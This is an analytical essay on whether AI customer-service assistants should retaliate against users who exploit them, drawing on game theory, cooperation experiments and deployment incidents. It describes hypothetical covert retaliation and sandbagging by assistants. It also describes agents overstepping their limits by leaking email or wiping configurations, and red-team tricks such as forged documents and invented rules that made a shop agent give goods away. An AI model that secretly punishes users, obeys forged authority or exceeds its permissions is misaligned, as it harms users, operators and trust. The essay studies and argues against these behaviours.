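# Should AI Assistants Deter Users Who Exploit Them? Weighing the Cost of Forgiveness against the Risks of Retaliation

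## What it means to exploit, forgive or deter

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that talk with people and carry out tasks for them. Many companies use them in customer service, where an assistant can look up an order, change a booking or pay out a refund without an employee. Their readiness to help suits honest customers, but dishonest ones can exploit it. Well-known work in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who cheat. Whether AI companies should build this strategy into their assistants depends on its drawbacks as well as its benefits, and on distinctions that everyday words like "forgiving" and "punishing" tend to blur.

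Suppose an online shop that sells bed linen has an assistant that reads customers' messages, checks their orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a set of sheets arrived torn and attaches a photo. In fact the sheets are fine. The customer made the photo with an image generator and hopes to keep both the sheets and the refund.

Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg*, from March 2026, describes a real claim much like this one at Boll & Branch, an American home goods brand. The rip did not look like frayed cotton, and one of the images still carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call, and the customer never replied. Lu, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported similar claims at Chinese online shops, where some buyers used AI to make photos of the fruit they had received look mouldy.

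An AI assistant doing the job of the Boll & Branch staff could turn down the claim once it concluded that the customer was lying. It is harder for the company that trains the model to decide whether to train the assistant to also penalize such a customer for the lie.

### The terms, applied to the refund

The company that trains and runs the model is the provider. The shop is the operator. It builds its service on the model and decides what the assistant may do there.

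A user exploits an assistant when they rely on its readiness to cooperate to gain something at the expense of the provider, the operator or other people. The lying customer fits this definition, but one who is merely stubborn does not. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) includes a sample dialogue in which an airline customer accepts that the policy rules out a refund, then asks for ten per cent, a voucher or some other gesture of goodwill. The agent politely declines each time. The customer is tiresome but hasn't deceived anyone or gained anything.

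A forgiving assistant may also refuse a bad request, but afterwards it treats the user like anyone else. If the lying customer comes back an hour later to ask how to wash a duvet cover, the assistant answers as well as it would for any other customer. It never tries to make the customer worse off. Retaliation is an act meant to make a user worse off because of what the user did earlier. The assistant would be retaliating if it recommended a washing temperature that would ruin the duvet cover in order to punish the customer for the photo.

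Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect a bad consequence, which anyone can impose. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Modern Retail that shops should share databases of people who repeatedly file fraudulent claims, and that lawmakers should set criminal penalties for creating images with intent to defraud. Either measure could deter a customer without the assistant punishing anyone.

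If the provider wants the assistant to punish, it has to train a general tendency, because nobody can list in advance every lie a customer might tell. This punitive disposition is a tendency to penalise those the model judges to have done wrong. The model may judge wrongly, and could take an honest customer for a cheat because their photos of torn sheets are badly lit. An honest user whom the assistant mistakes for an exploiter is a false positive.

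### The range of responses

Between paying the refund and harming the customer lie several intermediate steps.

| Response | What the assistant does in the refund case | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Pays the refund | Cooperation |
| Refuse | Declines, or asks for better evidence first | Boundary response |
| Warn | Tells the customer that the photo looks generated and that false claims can lead to a ban | Boundary response |
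| End the conversation | Closes the chat | Boundary response |
| Report to the operator | Passes the claim and the evidence to the shop's staff | Handover to central oversight |
| Secretly give worse service | Answers later questions badly while appearing to try | Retaliation |
| Act against the user | Cancels another, valid order | Retaliation |

An assistant gives a boundary response when it refuses a request, takes a cooler tone, warns the user or ends the conversation in order to stop an interaction rather than to hurt the user.

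Refusing some requests is an ordinary part of customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that have tools for returns and bookings and a written policy to follow. One airline task requires the agent to reject a customer's request to change a basic economy flight and to propose cancelling and rebooking instead. The refusal protects the airline while the customer still gets help. A shop's assistant can also withhold a refund while it checks the claim. Practical Ecommerce's *Fraud Prevention* lists a second photo angle, a short video, manual review and return of the product among the options, and warns that tools for detecting fake images can produce false positives.

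Assistants are not yet reliable even at this. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four banking agents on 107 tasks with simulated callers who had dishonest aims. The right outcome could be refusing, escalating to a human or leaving the account unchanged. The agents were secure in 49% to 65% of the tasks. One of the most common weaknesses was first-party fraud, in which customers make false claims about their own accounts, much as the linen customer does. An assistant that doesn't notice the lie can't retaliate, so a disposition to punish would help with these failures only if fear of it kept some callers from trying.

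Ending the conversation is a stronger step, though the user loses little. The AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models this ability in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reserves it for rare, extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive interactions. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* adds that the models should use it only after several attempts at redirection have failed, and not when users may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A single lie about sheets would probably not qualify. Even after the model ends a conversation, the user can open a new chat straight away, according to *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'*.

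Reporting moves the decision to people, and it is often a built-in option. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), for example, has fourteen environment tools, including one that transfers the customer to a human. The matter then falls under central oversight, meaning the monitoring, limits, warnings, bans and appeals that the provider or operator runs outside the model's own choices. The customer can lose an account because of a report, but the shop makes that decision and can hear the customer's side first. Pai and Xian required any escalation to state a correct reason, since a wrong one can mislead the human who receives it. An assistant that exaggerated its report to get the customer banned would still be retaliating, even though someone else imposed the ban.

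Secretly giving a user worse service crosses the line. AI researchers call intentionally downplaying or denying one's abilities sandbagging, and Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* opens with the example of a parent who decides a toddler has had enough raisins and says there are none left. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to be open about any help it withholds, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Hidden punishment is also a poor deterrent. A customer who never learns that the washing advice was deliberately bad has no reason to connect it with the photo, and other customers don't hear about it. Hidden punishment could deter people only if they generally believed assistants did this, and then honest customers would have reason to distrust the advice too.

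An assistant needs no special powers to act openly against a user, because the tools for serving customers can equally well be used to harm them. The same airline agent, for example, can cancel reservations and change the passengers on them.

### Where refusal ends and retaliation begins

Refusal and retaliation differ in purpose, which we can identify by asking what would count as success. A refusal succeeds when the shop keeps its money, even if the customer doesn't mind, while retaliation succeeds only if the customer loses something.

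By the same test, taking back a dishonest gain is not retaliation. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business that received an order based on an invalid code from its chatbot. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was not valid, which put the customer back where they started. Keeping the deposit to teach the customer a lesson would have been punishment.

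A forgiving assistant can still remember past behavior. Pai and Xian wrote tasks in which the same request is safe after a clean history and unsafe after a suspicious one. For example, a caller who gives the exact recovery code right after guessing one that was almost correct should be refused. If the linen customer files a second damage claim next month, the assistant can reasonably ask for a video, because the earlier lie is evidence about the new claim. But the lie is irrelevant to how the customer should wash a duvet cover, so giving bad washing advice because of it could only be retaliation.

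Tone is harder to classify. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) includes sanctions as part of accountability and recommends that assistants respond to bad conduct in proportion, starting with mild steps such as a more neutral manner. A curt reply that ends an unpleasant exchange is a boundary response, but curtness kept up for weeks so that the customer feels it looks more like a penalty.

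### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The theoretical case for retaliation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. A player receives T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for cooperating with a defector. The political scientist Robert Axelrod set T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table shows the points for the player who chooses the row.

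| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. The game also requires that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that players can't do better by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating every time.

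In the shop, the customer cooperates by telling the truth and defects by lying, while the assistant cooperates by refunding on the customer's word. An honest customer and a trusting assistant both do well, since the refund comes quickly and nobody has to investigate. If the customer lies to a trusting assistant, the customer gets T and the shop gets S. The numbers only rank the outcomes and are not sums of money.

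The game has only two moves, so "defect" has to cover everything from politely withholding a refund to harming the customer. A player who defects against a defector gets 1 point instead of 0 and also cuts the other's payoff from 5 to 1, so the same move protects the player and punishes the opponent. This limitation matters because a real assistant can protect itself without punishing the user.

When the game is repeated, defecting can earn less than cooperating if the other player responds to it. Suppose the same two players meet ten times. Against a partner who always cooperates, a constant defector collects 50 points and the partner gets nothing. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Against that partner, a constant defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, 14 in all, while a player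 who always cooperated would earn 30.

Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the 1980s with two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated game against one another. The first drew 14 entries and the second 63, and tit-for-tat won both, according to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). It was the simplest program entered in the first tournament, Axelrod notes on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*. For the second tournament, he drew game lengths from a distribution in which each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so the continuation probability δ, the chance that the same two players meet for another round, was about 0.997.

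Axelrod credited the success of tit-for-tat to five properties: it was nice (never the first to defect), provocable, forgiving, non-envious and simple. "Forgiving" means something different here than it does for an assistant. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), which measured how language models play the game, defines forgiveness as a propensity to cooperate again after an opponent defects. It scores retaliation separately, as the share of provocations that a player answers by defecting at once. Tit-for-tat retaliates and then forgives, whereas a forgiving assistant never retaliates, which its critics would call a weakness.

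The tournaments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. When Knight and colleagues ran the surviving programs of the second tournament 25,000 times, tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field also favored tit-for-tat, because entrants knew the earlier result and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time. In a larger field of 272 strategies, none of the original entries placed higher than 16th. Tit-for-tat also did worse when 1% of moves flipped by accident, and an assistant that misreads a photo makes a similar error. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation in some settings, but whether it would do so for a refund assistant depends on conditions such as how often the same parties meet and how well each can tell what the other did.

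### The comparison to make

Retaliation should be credited only with the false claims it prevents beyond those that other measures already prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop faces 1,000 false claims a month, and that refusals, video checks and account bans already prevent 900 of them. If adding retaliation raised the figure to 920, it would have prevented 20 more.

Checks on returns already burden honest customers. Maggie Kwasnica, who manages customer experience at the bag maker Bogg, complained to Modern Retail that people with genuine returns now "have to jump through all these additional hoops". Customers bear that burden whether the assistant forgives or retaliates, so it doesn't affect the comparison unless retaliation worked so well that shops could drop some of the checks. Retaliation would add the harm to honest customers whom the assistant punishes by mistake,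 any excessive harm to the guilty, and the chance that a model with a punitive disposition does serious damage in a setting very different from a linen shop.

A provider has reason to train its assistant to retaliate only if adding retaliation to all the other measures would prevent enough further exploitation to outweigh the extra harm it causes.

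## Estimating how readily people take advantage of machines

Retaliation can only prevent exploitation that people would otherwise attempt, so a provider needs some idea of how willing people are to exploit an assistant. Psychologists and economists have studied this willingness with games played for small sums, where people choose whether to cooperate with a partner they know is a machine. The games measure willingness under controlled conditions but don't show how much companies lose in practice.

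### Nine experiments on cooperative machines

Much of the worry that people will exploit cooperative machines goes back to *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), in which Karpus, Krüger and colleagues reported nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each participant played one game once, against either another person or an AI, and was truthfully told which. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with one another.

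Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines, but had not established why. People might be protecting themselves because they expect machines to be selfish, or they might expect machines to cooperate and take advantage of that. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked players in eight of the experiments what they expected their partner to do.

The clearest result came from the Trust game. Player one can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let player two decide. Player two then either shares, so that both get 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves player one with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so player two earned an extra 60 cents by not sharing. 75% of player twos shared when player one was human, compared with 34% when player one was an AI. Mistrust can't explain the difference, because player two already knew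 that player one had cooperated.

| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, player one | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, player two | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last choice | not asked | not asked | 43% | 22% |

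Players choose at the same time in both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. But in Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by giving way. In both games, people cooperated less with the AI than with a person, though they expected about as much cooperation from each.

People exploited the machine when it earned them money, not for the sake of winning. The Stag Hunt game tested this, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but still finishes ahead of the cooperator, who gets nothing. Few players defected, and the small difference in defection against human and AI partners was not statistically significant.

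For the last experiment, the researchers designed a game called Reciprocity. Player one trusts player two, who can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back. Passing it back can't earn player two anything extra, so it is purely a kindness. Player one then either splits the prize equally or keeps all of it. Only 22% split the prize with an AI that had passed the decision back, compared with 43% with a person, and those who kept everything felt much less guilty when their partner was an AI.

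The evidence is stronger for the Trust game, where the gap is far too large to be chance, than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In those two games the gap is 13 percentage points, which is significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers repeated the Trust and Chicken games with other descriptions of the AI, the exploitation in the Trust game persisted, but more people cooperated in Chicken than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic.

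Karpus and colleagues warned that people might exploit AI more easily if they knew it to be benevolent by default. Critics of forgiving assistants could make the same argument, but the experiments did not test it. The AI copied the human players' rates of cooperation, so it was no more benevolent than they were. The researchers compared machine partners with human ones. Testing the case for retaliation would require comparing machines that retaliate with machines that don't, and no machine could retaliate in these games because each was played only once.

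### Guilt, and the people behind the machine

If people exploit machines because doing so doesn't trouble their conscience, they should do it less in places where it does. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) tested 600 people in Japan on the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with 604 of the earlier American players. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese participants in the role of player two shared with an AI and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates were almost identical, at 42% with an AI and 41% with a person.

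Guilt followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported an average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a person. These findings are correlational, so guilt may not be what held the Japanese players back.

The researchers concluded that people in Japan do not exploit machines, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it was real. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the countries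 was not significant among players who expected cooperation.

In most of these games the AI's points went to nobody, so a player who took everything cost no one any money, unlike a customer who keeps both the sheets and the refund. Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in two of their repeat experiments by telling players that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Players still exploited the AI in the Trust game. But an unnamed institution is easy to ignore, and Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its payoff determined what another person earned.

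In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and other economists at Universitat Jaume I in Spain had people play the prisoner's dilemma with other people or with an artificial agent. The agent imitated a human player, and participants knew it acted on a human's behalf. In games played once, people cooperated with the agent as often as with a person. In games repeated for a limited number of rounds, they cooperated with the agent less than with a person and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

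This is hard to reconcile with the American results, where the gap appeared in single games. The human beneficiary might explain why the Spanish players showed no such gap in single games, but the agent also represented a human in the repeated games, where a gap did appear. Partners in the repeated games could respond to a defection in the next round, yet people still cooperated less with the agent than with one another.

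### The fair agents that broke promises

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. It covers both mistrust and exploitation, and it may extend beyond games, since drivers are more likely to refuse right of way to self-driving cars than to human drivers. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides the best experimental case against unconditional kindness because it compares machines with different dispositions as well as machines with people.

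The experiment involved 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent the other two messages, and the pair often agreed to cooperate, though the agreement wasn't binding.

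Some students played only with other students. The rest played with agents built on the language model GPT-4, each with one of three personas. The cooperative persona cared about both players' payoffs and helped the partner without competing. The selfish persona cared only about its own payoff. The fair persona wanted to maximise its own payoff but also valued fairness and its partner's feelings and payoff, while giving somewhat more weight to its own interests. None of the prompts included an instruction to cooperate, defect or break a promise.

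Students who knew they were playing machines cooperated with fair agents about as much as other students did with one another. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ), and less still with selfish agents, by nearly a full standard deviation. In a second version, the instructions said only that partners might be machines or humans. The shortfall with cooperative agents shrank to about a fifth of a standard deviation, so part of it depended on students being told that their partners were machines.

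The fair agents reached agreements with students more often than any other kind of partner. They usually kept those agreements, but occasionally they promised to cooperate and then defected. The cooperative agents always kept their promises. Students cooperated most with the fair agents, less with the cooperative agents, and least with the third kind, which broke many promises.

When a fair agent defected, it could not have been punishing its partner for anything the student had done in the game, because it never met the same student twice and both players chose at the same moment. The agents did review their earlier rounds, and an agent that had met several defectors may have trusted the next student less. Game theory experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed the broken promises mainly to aversion to risk (ending up with 10 points) and to inequality (getting less than their partner).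 Revenge was not among the four motives the experts could rate, but the rotation of partners makes it unlikely. Still, a student who kept the agreement when the agent broke it got 10 points instead of 70.

The agents also did not deter anyone in the usual sense, because a student earned more in each round by defecting, as in any prisoner's dilemma, and no later partner knew what the student had done. The best predictor of a student's cooperation was how much cooperation they expected from other students in the same condition. Students who met fair agents thought that most others were cooperating. Among those who met cooperative agents, some expected others to return the agents' cooperation and some expected others to exploit it. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents established a norm of cooperation.

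The broken promises may not have caused the extra cooperation, because the personas also changed what the agents wrote, and the fair agents' messages led to more agreements in the first place. To isolate the effect of defection, an experiment would have to hold the messages constant and vary only how often the agents defected. Evidence on the other side comes from *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), in which about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its commitment from one trial to the next, whether that partner was a person or an AI.

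Even if occasional defection earns respect, the finding is a stronger argument against an assistant that always complies than against a forgiving one. The cooperative agents went along with every deal and could not check whether the other player was sincere. A forgiving assistant can still refuse a refund, which protects the shop much as defection protected the fair agents.

### Repeated play with conversation

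Customers often return to the same shop, and they can talk to its assistant. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied repeated interaction and conversation together, with 234 participants at two British university laboratories between March and June 2026. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one (δ = 0.8). In three of the four groups, the partner was GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, which started each game with no memory of the previous ones. One group couldn't talk to it, one chatted with it before the first round of each game, and one chatted with it before every round. The fourth group chatted before every round with another participant, who was their partner in the game.

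The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Against a partner who never cooperates again after one defection, a selfish player does better by cooperating whenever δ is above (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20, or 0.35. Since δ was 0.8, cooperating with such a partner was more profitable.

People who couldn't talk to the AI cooperated in only 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less with another person than with the AI, although this difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. So once people could talk, they didn't cooperate less with a machine than with a person. In the older repeated games that Karpus and colleagues cite, cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew their partner was a machine.

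The AI in these games opened with cooperation at least nine times out of ten and rarely defected first, but once someone defected against it, it kept defecting for longer than people did. Tit-for-tat described its play best in every condition. It was therefore not forgiving in the sense used for assistants, and the high cooperation doesn't show that people treat an unconditionally kind machine well. But readiness to retaliate wasn't enough without conversation, since the silent version retaliated too and people exploited it far more.

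Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, and some of that rise may have come from people learning how the AI reacted. Chat could also have helped by letting the AI announce those reactions in advance. Anwar and Georgalos had no condition in which the AI talked but never retaliated, so they can't separate the effect of conversation from that of a credible threat of retaliation. The groups also played in different laboratories, those without chat and with human partners in Birmingham and the others in Lancaster, though both laboratories recruited similar students.

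People's messages and strategies differed depending on whether their partner was human. When writing to the AI, people reasoned more about payoffs and whether promises were believable, but they were no less sociable. Their messages to another person were short and mostly just proposed cooperation. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish in only about half the cases where the partner defected.

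Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices. Without chat, 40% always defected, and with chat almost nobody did. Among those who chatted before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against the AI, tit-for-tat disappeared and 40% always cooperated. Tit-for-tat and constant cooperation look identical as long as nobody defects, and the AI rarely defected, so the estimate doesn't quite show that people became unconditionally kind to it.

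People respond to incentives when they play machines. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemmas against learning algorithms, some of which imitated humans while others maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for when people should cooperate predicted their choices better against the profit-maximising algorithms than against the human-like ones. People may therefore act more strategically towards a machine that visibly pursues its own advantage. That helps deterrence if users expect a penalty, but it could also encourage them to look for lies that carry no penalty.

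### From the games to the assistant

American player twos betrayed the AI 66% of the time, but every one of them faced a choice that the researchers had designed to set profit against fairness, so that rate is not the share of users who would cheat an assistant. Most people who write to a shop's assistant want to know where their parcel is, and gain nothing by lying. If, to use an invented number, 50 of every 1,000 conversations offered a chance to profit from a false claim, and customers took that chance as often as the player twos did, 33 conversations would involve exploitation, compared with 660 if the 66% rate applied to all of them.

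Even the 33 could be too high or too low. Defecting was a permitted move in the games, and in the Trust game it required no deception, whereas the linen customer has to fake a photo and lie, and may be committing a crime. But a set of sheets costs far more than the 60 cents the player twos stood to gain, and a larger prize might tempt people who would not bother to cheat for so little.

The players were also anonymous strangers, and most played only once. A customer has usually given the shop a name, an address and a payment method, and may want to order again. Fear of losing the account or being caught can restrain customers even if the assistant never retaliates. The AI in the games also couldn't ask for evidence or pass a suspicious case to an employee, so people could exploit it in ways that a well-run shop would block.

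The weaker guilt people feel about exploiting machines probably carries over to AI assistants, at least in the United States. A customer who would feel bad about lying to a clerk may feel less bad about lying to an assistant, so a company that replaces clerks with assistants shouldn't count on guilt to keep claims honest. The current size of this effect is uncertain. The American and Japanese players made their choices before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few people had held a real conversation with an AI. The British students of 2026 were used to such conversations and treated a talking AI at least as well as they treated each other.

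Assistants talk to their users, so the games with chat are closer to an assistant's situation than the games without it. But the students used the chat to agree on a plan that benefited both sides, whereas a customer who sends a faked photo is using the chat to deceive.

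## Measuring what exploitation costs deployed assistants

People's willingness to exploit a machine costs a company money only when they get an opportunity, try it and succeed. The expected loss is therefore a product:

expected loss = interactions × share in which someone tries × share of tries that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose an online shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month. Customers make a false refund claim in 1% of them, 40% of those claims succeed, and the average refund is $80. The shop loses 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 × $80 = $3,200 a month, or 32 cents per conversation. These numbers are invented, but the 40% success rate is plausible because the banking agents in Pai and Xian's *FraudBench* failed 35% to 51% of their tasks.

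Retaliation can lower the loss from exploitation only by reducing how often people try to exploit the assistant. Better checks reduce the share of attempts that succeed, and limits on what the assistant may give away reduce the loss from each success. Who bears the loss depends on what people take.

| Kind of exploitation | Who mainly bears the loss | What a single loss consists of |
|---|---|---|
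| Talking an agent into free goods, refunds or discounts | Operator | The cost of the goods or the lost revenue |
| Taking computing time through fake or shared accounts | Provider or operator | The cost of running the model for someone who doesn't pay |
| Copying a model's outputs to train a rival model | Provider | Some computing time and part of its lead over the rival |
| Insulting or abusing the assistant | Provider or operator | The computing time for a few messages |
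| Using the assistant to harm third parties | The victims | Money, private data or safety |

### The shop that gave away tungsten cubes

There is no public estimate of how much businesses lose to customers who deceive their AI customer-service agents. The most detailed account of an agent losing goods this way comes from Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

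The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, started testing Claudius at once. They talked it into handing out many discount codes, which other people then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee had jokingly requested a tungsten cube, which made metal objects popular, and Claudius quoted prices for them without finding out what they cost. The shop's net value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss.

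One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Exploitation caused only some of the losses. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic did not separate the cost of these mistakes from that of the tricks, so the average loss per trick is unknown. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. Critics of forgiving assistants can fairly cite this, but an assistant can forgive users and still refuse the kind of bad deals that lost Claudius money.

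### How the shop returned to profit

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the shop's second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could create payment links to collect money before ordering. New instructions required it to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Quotes became higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic counted these required checks among the changes that helped most. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared, and it opened branches in New York and London.

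Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for leniency. After Cash was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals.

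The fall in discounts is a poor measure of the money saved, because a discount costs the shop part of the price and a refund costs all of it. Suppose a shop that sells everything for $10 gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 full refunds in a month, losing $300 in revenue. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it loses $40 on discounts and $300 on refunds, or $340 in total. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of its manager, Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so had many of the same blind spots.

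Cost information, payment in advance and required checks all helped protect the shop, and none of them was retaliation. Their separate contributions are harder to measure because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so they sought discounts less often without anyone being punished, although some moved on to other tricks.

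When an employee reported seeing several people take items without paying, Claudius tried to message them to demand payment, but it didn't know their names and couldn't trace them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic next invited outsiders to attack both versions of the shop. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in the paper's newsroom, where Claudius started with $1,000.

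At first only a few people could message Claudius, and it refused to order a PlayStation or sell cigarettes. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to announce a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another cited a nonexistent company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the journalists later returned the PlayStation.

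The second version, with the newer model and the manager, resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced forged company documents that appeared to suspend the manager's authority. Claudius warned Cash that they looked fabricated, and Cash first demanded confirmation, but after more discussion Cash accepted them and everything became free again. A minimum price in the checkout software that neither agent could change would have protected the shop even after Cash gave in.

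A loss of $1,000 comes to about $14 for each of 70 journalists, but an ordinary shop shouldn't expect to lose that much per customer, because the journalists were there to break the system and faced no consequences. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told the newspaper that this model had fewer guardrails than those the company offers its users. The first version needed human approval for purchases, but the approver was the reporter hosting the trial.

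Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. By June 2026 it had AI-run stores and cafés with no human decision-makers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026), and the agent at its San Francisco store had hired two full-time workers. An agent that can hire staff can lose more money than one that only sells snacks, but no loss figures are public for these businesses.

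### Agents with email and system access

Claudius could lose little more than its stock and cash. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested agents with much wider access. Each agent had an owner, an email account, memory that lasted between conversations and unrestricted use of the command line on its own virtual machine. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

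The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who were not their owners, even when the requests had no clear purpose and did not benefit the owner. The resulting harm depended on what the agent had access to.

| Access | What the agent did | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine | Privacy of the owner and other correspondents |
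| Changing its own email setup | Wiped the setup to protect a stranger's secret | The owner had to rebuild it, and the secret was still in the online mailbox |
| Running programs unattended | Exchanged messages with another agent for about an hour and left background programs running with no end point | Computing time |

In another test, an agent revealed its owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details, all of which the researchers had made up and planted in his mailbox.

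The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also ignored the software's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents are exploited. It is more useful for estimating the average loss, which depends partly on an agent's permissions, since an agent can leak an inbox only if it can read one. The team did not compare agents with more and fewer permissions, but the damage went well beyond what Claudius could have done with a fridge and $1,000. Cutting unnecessary permissions would reduce these losses regardless of the agent's attitude toward the people who exploit it.

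### Stolen computing time

The best figures on losses concern people who sign up for AI services without intending to pay, some of whom resell the access. A free trial of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses expensive computing power.

The payments company Stripe screens sign-ups for AI businesses. Lin and Wang reported in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four fast-growing AI businesses in two months, which prevented an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs. That is about $8 per trial, or an average of $550,000 per business per month.

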